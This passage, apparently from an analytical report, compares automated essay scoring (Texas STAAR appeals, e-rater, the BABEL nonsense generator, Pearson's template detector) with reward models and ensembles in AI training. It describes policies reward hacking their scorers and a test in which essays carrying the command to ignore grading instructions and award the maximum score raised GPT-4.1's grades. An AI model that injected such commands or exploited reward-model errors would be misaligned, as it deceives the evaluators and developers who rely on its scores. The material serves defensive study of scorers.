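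The engine's lead over human readers in the random sample is less impressive than it looks. The engine's figure measures agreement with the final human score, which an expert has sometimes corrected, while the human figure measures agreement between two ordinary readers. Some of the responses in the sample had also been used to train the engine. Still, the engine met the agency's accuracy targets on all 24 questions, and for nearly every student group on each question. The exceptions were boys and students still learning English; the engine missed a target for each group on one two-point question.

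The confidence model does find responses that the engine scores less accurately. On low-confidence responses, agreement between the engine and human readers was 14.6 percentage points lower than in the random sample. But agreement between two humans was also 5.9 points lower, so part of the drop comes from the responses being harder to score. On two of the one-point questions, the engine matched the human score on low-confidence responses at least as often as two people matched each other, so human reading probably added little accuracy there.

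On essays, people shared even more of the difficulty. QWK between two human readers was 0.27 lower on low-confidence essays than on the random sample, and QWK between each engine model and a human was about 0.30 lower. Much of the uncertainty would remain with any scorer, but sending these essays to people still helps because two readers score each one and an expert can settle large disagreements.

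The agency's figures allow a rough estimate of how many disagreements between the engine and human readers this routing catches on short answers. Of every 100 short answers outside the random sample, the state sent about 18 to people because of low confidence, and the readers disagreed with the engine on about five of those. The random sample suggests that readers would disagree with the engine on about 13 if they read all 100, so about eight disagreements were among the answers that people never read.

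The confidence model therefore found nearly two-fifths of the disagreements by selecting less than a fifth of the answers, about twice as many as random selection would have found. Across the whole test, a human reader would have given a different score to more than 400,000 of the short answers that the engine scored alone. Human readers often disagree with each other, so not all of these are engine errors, but there are too many to treat high confidence as proof that a score is right.

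The flags had mixed results. One flag marks responses with many words absent from the engine's training data. Experts gave zeros to 97% to 100% of these, depending on the question, so the agency has considered no longer sending them to people. Another flag marks essays whose two model scores are more than a point apart, or very short essays that score above the minimum. Expert scores for these varied widely, and the share getting zero for ideas ranged from 8% in third grade to 48% in sixth grade.

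### The Dallas appeals

Families and school districts can ask for a human to rescore a response. The agency charges $50 but waives the fee if the score goes up. Dallas ISD sent in 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). About 43% of the answers the district sent in the year before received higher scores.

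One Dallas high school submitted 59 tests and got higher scores on 22, which moved seven students from failing their English test to passing. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* reports that in Arlington, another Texas district, scores rose on 25% of the tests from grades 3–8 that the state had returned by early August 2025. Test results also matter to schools, because the state uses them to rate schools and can take over a district after five years of failing grades at one school.

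A group of other districts had already challenged automated scoring in a lawsuit to block the 2024 school ratings. They lost in July 2025. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals reasoned that a rescore shows whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. The districts had offered no testimony from testing experts, while the state's experts supported the engine. The deciding question was whether the education commissioner had exceeded his legal powers, so the ruling is weak evidence about the engine's accuracy.

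The court's point about rescoring is correct for any single essay, but a large number of rescores could show whether the engine is consistently too harsh. If it were, rereading a random batch would raise more scores than it lowered. The appeals cannot provide this comparison, because districts choose which tests to send and the state doesn't allow scores to go down. The agency made a similar argument in a letter to one superintendent, saying that districts tend to submit tests with a reasonable chance of changing. It added that people had originally scored some of the rescored responses.

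In the 2024 random sample, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human score on about 46% of essays, although the two averages were almost the same. If roughly half of those human scores were higher, ordinary variation would raise the ideas score on nearly a quarter of essays reread at random. Counting only the increases would make the engine look too harsh on those essays.

Choosing plausible cases to submit could explain why 28% of about 21,600 submitted tests statewide had changed scores in July 2025, and why 35% of Dallas's had. But Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests and got higher scores on 85% of them. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded. Careful selection might explain part of this, but increases that large suggest a problem with how the state scored that essay.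 The 2024 evaluation can't settle the question because it covers a different year's test.

Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students got extra credit after a later manual review. The review covered answers in which students typed a number, word or short phrase, and the agency said that its automated scoring engine had graded none of them. Reviewers could decide, for example, to accept "ferst" for "first". The extra credit is evidence of overly strict answer rules, not of errors by the engine that scores essays.

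### Who complains about a score that is too high?

As with the GRE's score reviews, nobody has a reason to challenge a score that seems too high, and Texas would not lower it if they did. The appeals can therefore reveal harsh scoring but provide almost no evidence about generous scoring.

The engine sometimes scores essays too generously. Human readers gave 41% of the low-confidence sixth-grade essays a zero for ideas, while the engine gave a zero to only 17%. There were 69,199 of these essays, so without the reread, at least 15,000 would have kept points for ideas that human readers decided they hadn't earned. The state could correct these scores without waiting for a complaint because the confidence model had already sent the essays to people.

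The errors went in both directions. On low-confidence fourth-grade essays, the engine's average score for ideas was 0.43 points higher than the human readers' average. On the ninth-grade essay, its average for conventions was 0.44 points lower than theirs. An appeals process would draw complaints about the ninth-grade scores but few about the fourth-grade ones, even though the errors were about the same size.

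This matters for reward models because reward hacking produces scores that are too high, and nobody appeals against an inflated reward. A system that waited for complaints would miss the errors that do the most damage. Developers need to choose some responses for review whether or not anyone objects, as Texas does with its random sample. (How many they need to check is a separate statistical question.)

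### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Garcia Hernandez's *H.B. No. 167* proposed a ban on using artificial intelligence to score written answers on state tests. Texas instead kept automated scoring and added more human rereading through House Bill 8, which the governor signed on September 17, 2025. According to Raise Your Hand Texas (2025), an education advocacy group, House Bill 8 also replaces STAAR with a new assessment system in the 2027–28 school year.

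The new system may leave less time for the checks that Texas used in 2024. Raise Your Hand Texas' *Across the Lawn* (2025), a summary of the bill written shortly before final passage, lists a requirement to return raw scores within two business days of completion. In 2024, the developers retrained the engine a few days after testing ended. If the two-day limit applies to essays, the state would have to retrain much earlier or report some scores before the retrained engine was ready.

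House Bill 8 also requires automatic human rescoring of some essays from 2027–28. The Texas Education Agency (2026) has done this since December 2025, sending essays for rescoring when a student's total is within one point of the next performance level. Region 4 ESC's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026), a briefing from a regional education service centre, lists the process as part of the 2025–26 testing programme.

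The new rule selects essays by how much a small error would matter to the student, whereas low-confidence routing selects them by how likely the engine is to be wrong. It also helps students whose families or schools would not have risked the fee. But it covers only students who score just below a performance level. Suppose errors put 50 students one point below a level they should have reached, and give another 50 the minimum score for a level they should have narrowly missed. Even if the human readers made no mistakes, the rule would correct only the first 50 scores and leave the other 50 too high.

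## How do scoring programmes flag abnormal essays, and what do the flags miss?

If an engine overrates an essay with high confidence and no person reads it, neither a comparison of scores nor a confidence threshold will catch the error. Testing programmes therefore also check the text itself for signs of abnormality and flag essays that show them, whatever score the engine gives. Many of the tricks that inflated scores from early engines, such as repeating paragraphs, were easy to describe, so simple software could detect them without interpreting the essay's meaning.

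Ordinary accuracy figures don't show whether an engine needs flags for abnormal essays. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, complained that most papers proposing new engines report only their QWK agreement with human readers. If one essay in several thousand is nonsense, an engine can misscore every nonsense essay and still have an excellent QWK.

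### What the flags measure

An ETS patent shows how flags can work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Systems and methods for treatment of aberrant responses*, describe measures for ten kinds of abnormality. To detect repetition, the software divides the number of different content words in an essay by the total number of content words. It then compares this ratio with those of a set of reference essays:

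z = (essay's ratio − average ratio) / standard deviation of the ratios

Suppose the average ratio is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A student writes 200 content words, 120 of them different, so the ratio is 0.60 and z is 0. If the student pastes a second copy of the essay, there are 400 content words but still only 120 different ones. The ratio falls to 0.30 and z to −6, which is far outside the normal range. But if the student instead repeats one sentence with ten content words, z is only about −0.6, and the essay looks ordinary. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) reports that a statistical detector had the same difficulty, because essays with only a few repeated sentences are very similar to the originals.

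A ratio can also be too high, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign that the essay has no central idea. The other measures are just as simple. Several use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. The last column of this table gives illustrative examples of honest essays that might set off each flag:

| Abnormality | What the software measures | Possible false alarm |
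|---|---|---|
| Copying the prompt | High similarity to the prompt | An essay that quotes the prompt to rebut it |
| Ignoring the prompt | Low similarity to the prompt | An answer built on a long analogy |
| Off-topic content | Few words that are common in on-topic essays but rare elsewhere | An original choice of example |
| Answering another question | More similarity to other prompts than to its own | An essay that compares two issues |
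| No recognisable structure | Few transitions, such as from a main point to a conclusion | A story or a poem |
| Too many problems | Errors per word, or unusual word lengths | An essay by a beginner in English |
| Abnormal length | Number of words and sentences | An essay by a very fast typist |

MY Access!'s *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions* (2026), a guide to a classroom scoring service, describes a cruder flag that marks essays as off-topic if they have too few keywords related to the task. A student could presumably avoid it by adding such keywords to an irrelevant essay.

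In the patent, one "fatal" sign is enough to flag an essay, while "non-fatal" signs may count only in combination. This choice greatly affects how many honest essays are flagged. Suppose an engine has ten independent, normally distributed measures, and each flags essays more than two standard deviations from the average in one direction. Each measure would flag about 2.3% of honest essays. About 21% would set off at least one flag, but only about 2% would set off two or more. Moving every threshold out to three standard deviations would cut the 21% to about 1.3%, but milder abuse would get through. Zhang and colleagues leave the thresholds to trial and error or empirical studies.

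### A zero or a human reader

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the programme does with flagged essays. Having a person read them costs the programme some money, but automatically giving them a zero could make an honest student lose a university place.

In its high-stakes tests, ETS sends flagged essays to human readers. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that their research led to a flag for repeated text, which sends an essay to human readers without an e-rater score. In its Criterion classroom service, ETS gives students a score with a warning that their essay is unlike others on the topic. The patent also allows for automatically giving abnormal essays a low score.

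The Texas Education Agency uses both automatic zeros and human readers. If it automatically gave zeros to responses flagged for unfamiliar words, instead of having people review them, up to three in every hundred of those responses would wrongly get a zero.

A good test of a flag that calls in a human reader is whether it finds essays that people and the engine would score differently. Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016) applied this test to e-rater's flags on four writing tasks, using several measures, in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*. Some flags picked out likely disagreements more consistently than others across the tasks and measures. They also tested whether they could predict how far human and machine scores would differ. On three of the four tasks, e-rater had relatively little difficulty and its scores tracked human scores reasonably well, which presumably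 left few large gaps to predict.

The patent adds such a prediction as a further check on essays that set off no flag. Developers fit a model, such as a weighted sum of features, to the gap between human and machine scores on essays that have both. If the predicted gap for a new essay is too large, a person may review it. The features can include how long the student took to write the essay and the student's ethnicity, gender or native language. Given e-rater's history of overrating essays from mainland China, using a student's background might well improve the predictions. But two identical essays could then be treated differently because of who wrote them.

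### BABEL

In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at Tulane University and MIT, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL, with three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard. Perelman writes that it took only four weeks of weekly meetings. They based the design largely on a published description of e-rater's features. A user entered one to three keywords, and BABEL returned a nonsense essay of about 500 words, many of them long and rare. One essay included the sentence "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession."

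Four engines, including e-rater and a version of MY Access!, gave BABEL essays high scores. Pearson, another testing company, refused to let Perelman try its engine because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work". To test e-rater, he paid to use ETS's online practice version of the GRE. He mixed paragraphs from pairs of BABEL essays to make longer ones and submitted 38 essays in all. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Of those 16, 14 were 950 to 999 words long.

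ETS responded by building a detector. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from five writing tasks. A 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none of them. For comparison, the researchers collected about 97,000 good-faith essays by real test takers, chosen to have a similar spread of e-rater scores.

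The detector is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether an essay came from BABEL. Cahill and colleagues trained it on 80% of the essays and tested it on the rest, where it flagged all 21,851 BABEL essays and none of the 19,409 genuine ones.

It did this using only the features that e-rater already used for scoring. Because e-rater adds up weighted features, it can reward an essay for vocabulary that no student would use. A decision tree can instead learn that honest essays never go above a certain level. Cahill and colleagues compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two groups have identical distributions and 1 when they do not overlap. For sophistication of vocabulary, the statistic was 1.00 on all five tasks.

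The researchers then ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests. It flagged 90 of them, or about one in 4,800. (The paper's abstract gives 76, the figure for only one of the five tasks.) Human readers had already judged 58 of the 90 unscorable and given 31 a score of 1 and one a score of 2.

Probably none of these essays came from BABEL, so every flag was technically a false alarm. The flags were still useful, because the essays were very poor and had some of the features that e-rater overrates. One, about flatworms, mentioned "characteristic predators", apparently meaning natural predators. Having people read all 90 essays would cost almost nothing.

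### What the detector leaves unfixed

Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem" because no student can run BABEL during an exam. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater rewards length and rare words regardless of meaning, and detecting BABEL's output does not correct this. A 2016 version of e-rater still gave BABEL essays mostly 3s and 4s on the two GRE-style tasks, and almost entirely 5s on a task that asked test takers to compare two sources. Perelman expects students to memorise rare words and pad their sentences, which would exploit the same weakness without setting off the flag.

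Some evidence suggests that raising a score with rare words is harder than it sounds. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80–90% of the essays. Perelman points out that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, so the experiment does not rule out larger gains from heavier use. But a student who forced in many more rare words under time pressure would probably misuse some of them, and a human reader would notice.

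That human reader is ETS's best answer to Perelman. Cahill and colleagues note that on a test such as the GRE, a BABEL essay would go to an expert because its human and machine scores would be far apart, so the engine doesn't need to understand the essay itself. Perelman seems right about the engine, but ETS also seems right that the GRE's design would have caught complete nonsense. This answer is much weaker for a test that relies mainly on machine scores, as the TOEFL now appears to do, although its current engine may have different weaknesses.

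Cahill and colleagues also tried to measure what BABEL essays lack by calculating how closely related the words in an essay are on average. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. On an opinion task, honest essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, and the two groups barely overlapped, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.98. On the task comparing two sources, the averages were 0.103 and 0.093, and the statistic was only 0.60.

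The statistic is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of BABEL and honest essays that fall below that threshold. With a statistic of 0.60, a threshold that caught 90% of BABEL essays would also flag at least 30% of honest ones. This measure is closer to what readers care about than a detector for one program's output, but it would be far too imprecise to use alone for separating BABEL essays from honest ones.

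### Memorised templates

Students can't use BABEL in an exam, but they can memorise an essay with gaps and fill them with words from the question. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice on the Pearson Test of English. One template found online begins, "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge". Websites, influencers and test-preparation companies promote such templates as a sure way to get a high score.

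Templates are harder to flag than nonsense because the English is fluent and the student may have written much of the essay. Teachers also encourage students to learn stock openings and transitions, so there is no clear point where preparation becomes cheating. The patent by Zhang and colleagues lists memorised text as a kind of abnormality, but none of its ten sets of measures is designed to detect it.

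People also find templates hard to spot. Two raters judging whether each of 4,000 responses used a template agreed on 77.25% of them, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of only 0.446. Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they see it, and recognise it only after reading nearly the same words several times. Perelman recounts how readers at Brooklyn College once found a whole batch of essays with the same connecting words in the same order, paragraph after paragraph, though any one of those essays might have seemed merely well organised.

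Pearson's detector compares each response with the prompt and a list of known templates, allowing for small changes in wording. It then calculates the number and share of words in the response that match neither. A random forest uses these and similar measures to classify whether the response relies heavily on a template. The developers used 213 responses for training and 106 for testing. They set a cautious threshold to avoid penalising honest test takers.

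The detector caught 32 of the 55 heavily templated responses in the test set (58.2%) and raised no false alarms among the other 51. The lack of false alarms is encouraging but not conclusive, because a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of responses that weren't heavily templated would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of 51. Some of the 23 responses it missed used templates that weren't on its list. On others, the human raters had been stricter than the detector.

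After Pearson released the first version, the detection rate fell steadily. Test takers had switched to new templates, and people on social media were discussing how the "algorithm had changed". Pearson added the new templates and began searching for others automatically. Each release raised the detection rate, which then fell until the next one.

The detector had one good effect on what students learn. Samant and colleagues found that online videos increasingly tell test takers to answer the question, fill the gaps in templates with more than single words, and avoid language errors. A flag is useful if it makes cheating about as much work as writing a proper essay, even if templates never disappear.

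This is probably the closest essay testing comes to reward hacking. Pearson had months between releases because information about the detector took time to spread among test takers. A policy gets its reward after every batch of responses, so it could shift from a flagged phrase to an unflagged one within a single training run.

### Essays that give the scorer instructions

Scorers based on language models can resist some of the old tricks, as the GPT-5-based system did with duplicated answers. Its developers, Walsh and Ivan, who work for the company that runs the test, also tested it by pairing answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 on the 1–5 scale when the new question assessed a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it assessed the same skill.

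Even in the first case, only 35% of the mismatched answers got the lowest possible score, so Walsh and Ivan still see value in flagging unusual responses. The smaller drop in the second case suggests that a generic answer about teamwork could earn some credit on many teamwork questions. Adding one stock sentence promising to be "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental" raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28. The gain is small, but the researchers tried only one sentence, and students could memorise several.

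Language models also allow a new kind of manipulation called prompt injection, in which the essay contains instructions to the scorer. A model prompted to score essays receives its grading instructions and the student's essay as text, and it may follow commands in either. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports a small test on 100 ninth-grade essays. The researchers added a command to ignore the previous grading instructions and award the maximum score. GPT-4.1 raised its scores by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

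This was a simple prompt with no protection, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what a careful testing programme should expect. Developers can tell the model to treat everything between certain markers as part of the essay, never as instructions. A flag for phrases such as "ignore the grading instructions" would also be easy to add, although students could reword the command. A human reader would spot most injected commands immediately.

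A less obvious trick is to list as many plausible answers as possible. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) tested this and other gaming strategies on a short-answer engine before training it to resist them. These lists were especially hard to classify correctly. As with templates, part of such a response may be legitimate, because a student with partial knowledge may well include the right answer.

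Casabianca and colleagues recommend fine-tuning language-model scorers on enough examples of each type of abnormal response, labelled with the scores they should receive. That could reduce the need for separate flags, but developers would still have to know which types to include.

### Honest writers who look abnormal

Flags can be very precise and require few extra readings when developers know exactly what they are looking for. ETS's BABEL detector flagged so few real essays that, at the same rate, the GRE's 1.3 million essays in 2012 would have needed only about 270 extra readings. But the detector covers only one kind of nonsense, and each new abuse needs another flag or an update to an old one. A programme could try to catch new abuses by flagging anything unusual, but a single measure that flagged 2.3% of essays would require about 30,000 readings at that volume.

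Many of those essays would come from honest writers. Zhang and colleagues' list of abnormal responses includes poems and highly metaphorical writing as well as random typing. Developers reasonably leave such responses out of the engine's training data, but the engine then has no basis for scoring an original essay fairly. Poor spelling can cause a similar problem. Walsh and Ivan randomly changed characters in students' answers and found that their system's average score hardly moved until about 30% of the characters were wrong. A flag for unfamiliar words might have stopped many of those answers from being scored, even though this system could still interpret them and the test was not meant to measure spelling.

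A programme that gives flagged essays an automatic zero should therefore reserve its flags for abuses that are almost impossible to commit by accident. If people read the flagged essays instead, the programme can use stricter thresholds and catch subtler abuse, as long as it has enough readers.

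## Can several reward models stand in for a second reader?

People read very few of the responses a policy generates during training, so there is usually no human score to compare with the reward. Developers can instead use an ensemble of reward models, hoping that if one overrates a response, the others will not. How well this works depends partly on the rule that combines the scores, but much more on whether the models make the same mistakes.

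### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues tested three rules. The simplest takes the mean of the scores. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, so a response earns a high reward only if every model rates it highly. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation starts from the mean and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance

The variance measures how widely the models' scores are spread, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

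Suppose five models score two responses to the same prompt. One response is an exploit, which gets high scores without being good, and the models give it 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 and −1.2. The other is an honest answer, which gets 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The table shows the reward under each rule with λ = 0.5. It also shows the rewards if the fifth model makes the same mistake as the others and gives the exploit 2.0.

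| Rule | Honest answer | Exploit, fifth model disagrees | Exploit, all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | −1.20 | 1.80 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.95 |

When the fifth model gives the exploit a low score, the exploit still scores higher than the honest answer under the mean, but the honest answer scores higher under the minimum and the variance rule. (The variance here is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by four, one less than the number of models. Coste and colleagues divide by the number of models, which would give the exploit 0.52 instead of 0.32 and leave the order unchanged.) The median would do worse than the mean, giving the exploit 1.9, because it doesn't depend on how low the lowest score is. When all five models agree, the exploit scores higher under every rule.

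The two cautious rules get the first case right only because the model that disagrees happens to be correct. If the response were excellent and the fifth model had scored it too low, the scores would be the same, and the minimum would reject a good answer. A testing programme would have another person read such an essay. A fixed rule adds no new information about the response, so developers can only choose which kind of mistake to risk.

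### Why the scores need a shared zero point

Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so all of a model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a constant that differs from model to model. These shifts matter when a rule compares scores from different models.

Suppose the fifth model in the example adds 3 to both its scores. It now gives the exploit 1.8 and the honest answer 4.0, so it still scores the honest answer 2.2 points higher. But the lowest score is now 1.8 for the exploit and 0.9 for the honest answer, so the minimum rule picks the exploit. The variance rule also picks the exploit, by 1.91 to 0.70, because the fifth model's 4.0 now counts as disagreement about the honest answer. The gap between the two means is still 0.32.

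Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pushes the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero. A model that would have scored a pair 5 and 3 moves towards 1 and −1, which keeps the two-point gap. Adjusting each model's average score across all prompts would not be enough, because the constant can differ between prompts.

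### Two studies from 2023

Coste and colleagues provided the most encouraging early evidence. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger gold model took the place of human annotators. It had 7 billion parameters, compared with 1.4 billion for the policy and between 7 million and 1.3 billion for the reward models. In one version, the researchers also reversed 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

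The first test used best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. Selecting answers by the ensemble's minimum score or by the variance rule showed no overoptimisation, but selecting by the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

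Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality.

The researchers also tracked how much the reward models disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated, which is the kind of error an ensemble can catch.

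Eisenstein and colleagues at Google suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained language model would share too many errors. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

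On ordinary test data, the largest of the 25 models predicted human preferences between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Similar accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence of how models will behave on responses selected for high scores.

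The researchers used best-of-n selection to choose summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared them with summaries from the unoptimised policy. Summaries chosen by the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining won 90% of these comparisons. Those chosen by ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3%, and those chosen by single models won 85.3%. Different pretraining more than doubled an ensemble's gain over a single model, from 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points.

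The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a dialogue policy on an ensemble of reward models whose members had different pretraining. The share of the policy's answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so annotators had shown no preference for lists. Policies trained on each of three individual members of the ensemble also reached about 50%.

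In the Reddit task, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with news articles, policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. (A method that measures distance from the training data directly would not depend on disagreement.)

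### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles usually do better than single reward models, but they differ on how much overoptimisation remains. Greater diversity in Coste and colleagues' ensembles cannot explain the difference, because their five models shared the same pretraining, which was the weaker arrangement in the Google study.

A better explanation is that the studies differed in which errors they could detect. Coste and colleagues used the gold model's scores as their measure of quality. If the gold model overrated lists, the reward models would learn to do the same from its labels, and a policy that wrote nothing but lists would get an excellent gold score. The experiment could detect only the reward models' mistakes in imitating the gold model. Many of those mistakes presumably came from the reversed labels and the reward models' small size, and could vary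 from one model to another.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and examined the policies' writing, so they could find faults that every reward model had missed. They found more reward hacking when they evaluated the policies with a separate language model that had not seen the preference data than with the larger reward model, which had been trained on the same data as the ensemble. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, while Coste and colleagues compared policies at points along runs of mostly fixed length.

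The studies are therefore compatible. Ensembles seem to protect well against errors that only one model makes, and the first study mostly tested those errors. The second study's results are a better guide to training on human preferences, even though its models are now old.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that the three rules are versions of a single formula:

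reward = −β · log( average of exp(−R/β) )

where R stands for each model's score and the average is over the models. One way to understand the formula is to imagine an adversary who wants to make the reward as low as possible by giving some models more weight than others. The adversary pays a charge for moving away from equal weights, and β sets the price.

If β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights is too large, so the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, so the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

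In the example, λ = 0.5 therefore corresponds to β = 1. The full formula then scores the exploit at 0.25 and the honest answer at 1.00, close to the variance rule's 0.32 and 1.00.

The variance rule and the full formula can also give very different results. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β, though they note that the two don't have to be equal. If β = 0.1, λ is 5, and the variance rule gives the exploit about −8.7, although no model scored it below −1.2. The full formula gives −1.04. The variance rule is inaccurate here because four high scores and one very low one are far from a normal distribution.

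Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the typical error with five models is about 71% of the true variance, and that reducing it to 20% would take 51 models. They still recommend the variance rule as the default, because a few models estimate the finer details of the distribution even less accurately. It may help that the size of the penalty seems not to matter much, since Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well.

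The formula makes the choice between the rules less arbitrary, but it can't correct an error that all the models share. If all five score an exploit at about 2, the formula also scores it at about 2 for every value of β.

### Why more models do not fix shared errors

If developers trained a reward model many times with different random seeds and averaged the scores, errors that vary from run to run would cancel out, but errors common to all the runs would remain.

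Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble grows, the true quality of a policy trained on its mean approaches that of a policy trained on the average of infinitely many such models. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the gap. If the infinite average equals true quality, the policy becomes as good as one trained on true quality. If that average overrates lists, a bigger ensemble makes the policy's overuse of lists more predictable but doesn't remove it.

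The proof assumes that training finds the best possible policy for the given reward and KL penalty. It also gives little guidance on how many models a developer needs, because the bound contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2m/β)/β, where m is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With m = 2 and β = 0.1, that is about 2 × 10¹⁸. The constant may be far smaller in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

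*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that developers can't find shared errors from the ensemble's scores alone either. If five models all give a response 2.0, the response may deserve 2.0, or it may deserve 0.5 and all five may overrate it by 1.5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the scores can tell the cases apart. Developers need outside evidence, such as a human reading or an automatic check of a maths answer.

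Most ensembles fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between models' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent models:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five reward models with uncorrelated errors count as five independent models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.67, and even an unlimited number of models would count as only two.

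Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Averaging four independent models would halve the typical error, but averaging this panel would reduce it by only about 18%. The panel could be somewhat better than this estimate, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model and, as they point out, that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

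### Tests with newer models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models from different companies make independent errors, using nine LLM judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

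The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect nine independent judges to all be wrong on fewer than one. The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried a task closer to reward modelling, choosing the better of two responses, and the effective number of independent judges was 2.0.

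Even these figures may be too optimistic about how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models underestimated the rate of such failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended tasks. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model almost always had the right answer, but most responses in reward modelling are open-ended.

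Correlated reward models can still help select responses. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems, and used up to five reward models to pick one answer per problem. The best single model picked a correct answer for 9 problems, the mean of all five for 12, and the minimum and the variance rule for 13 each. The differences between the rules could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all possible panels, five models did better than one by about three percentage points. The small model rarely produced a correct answer, so the test left little room for larger gains.

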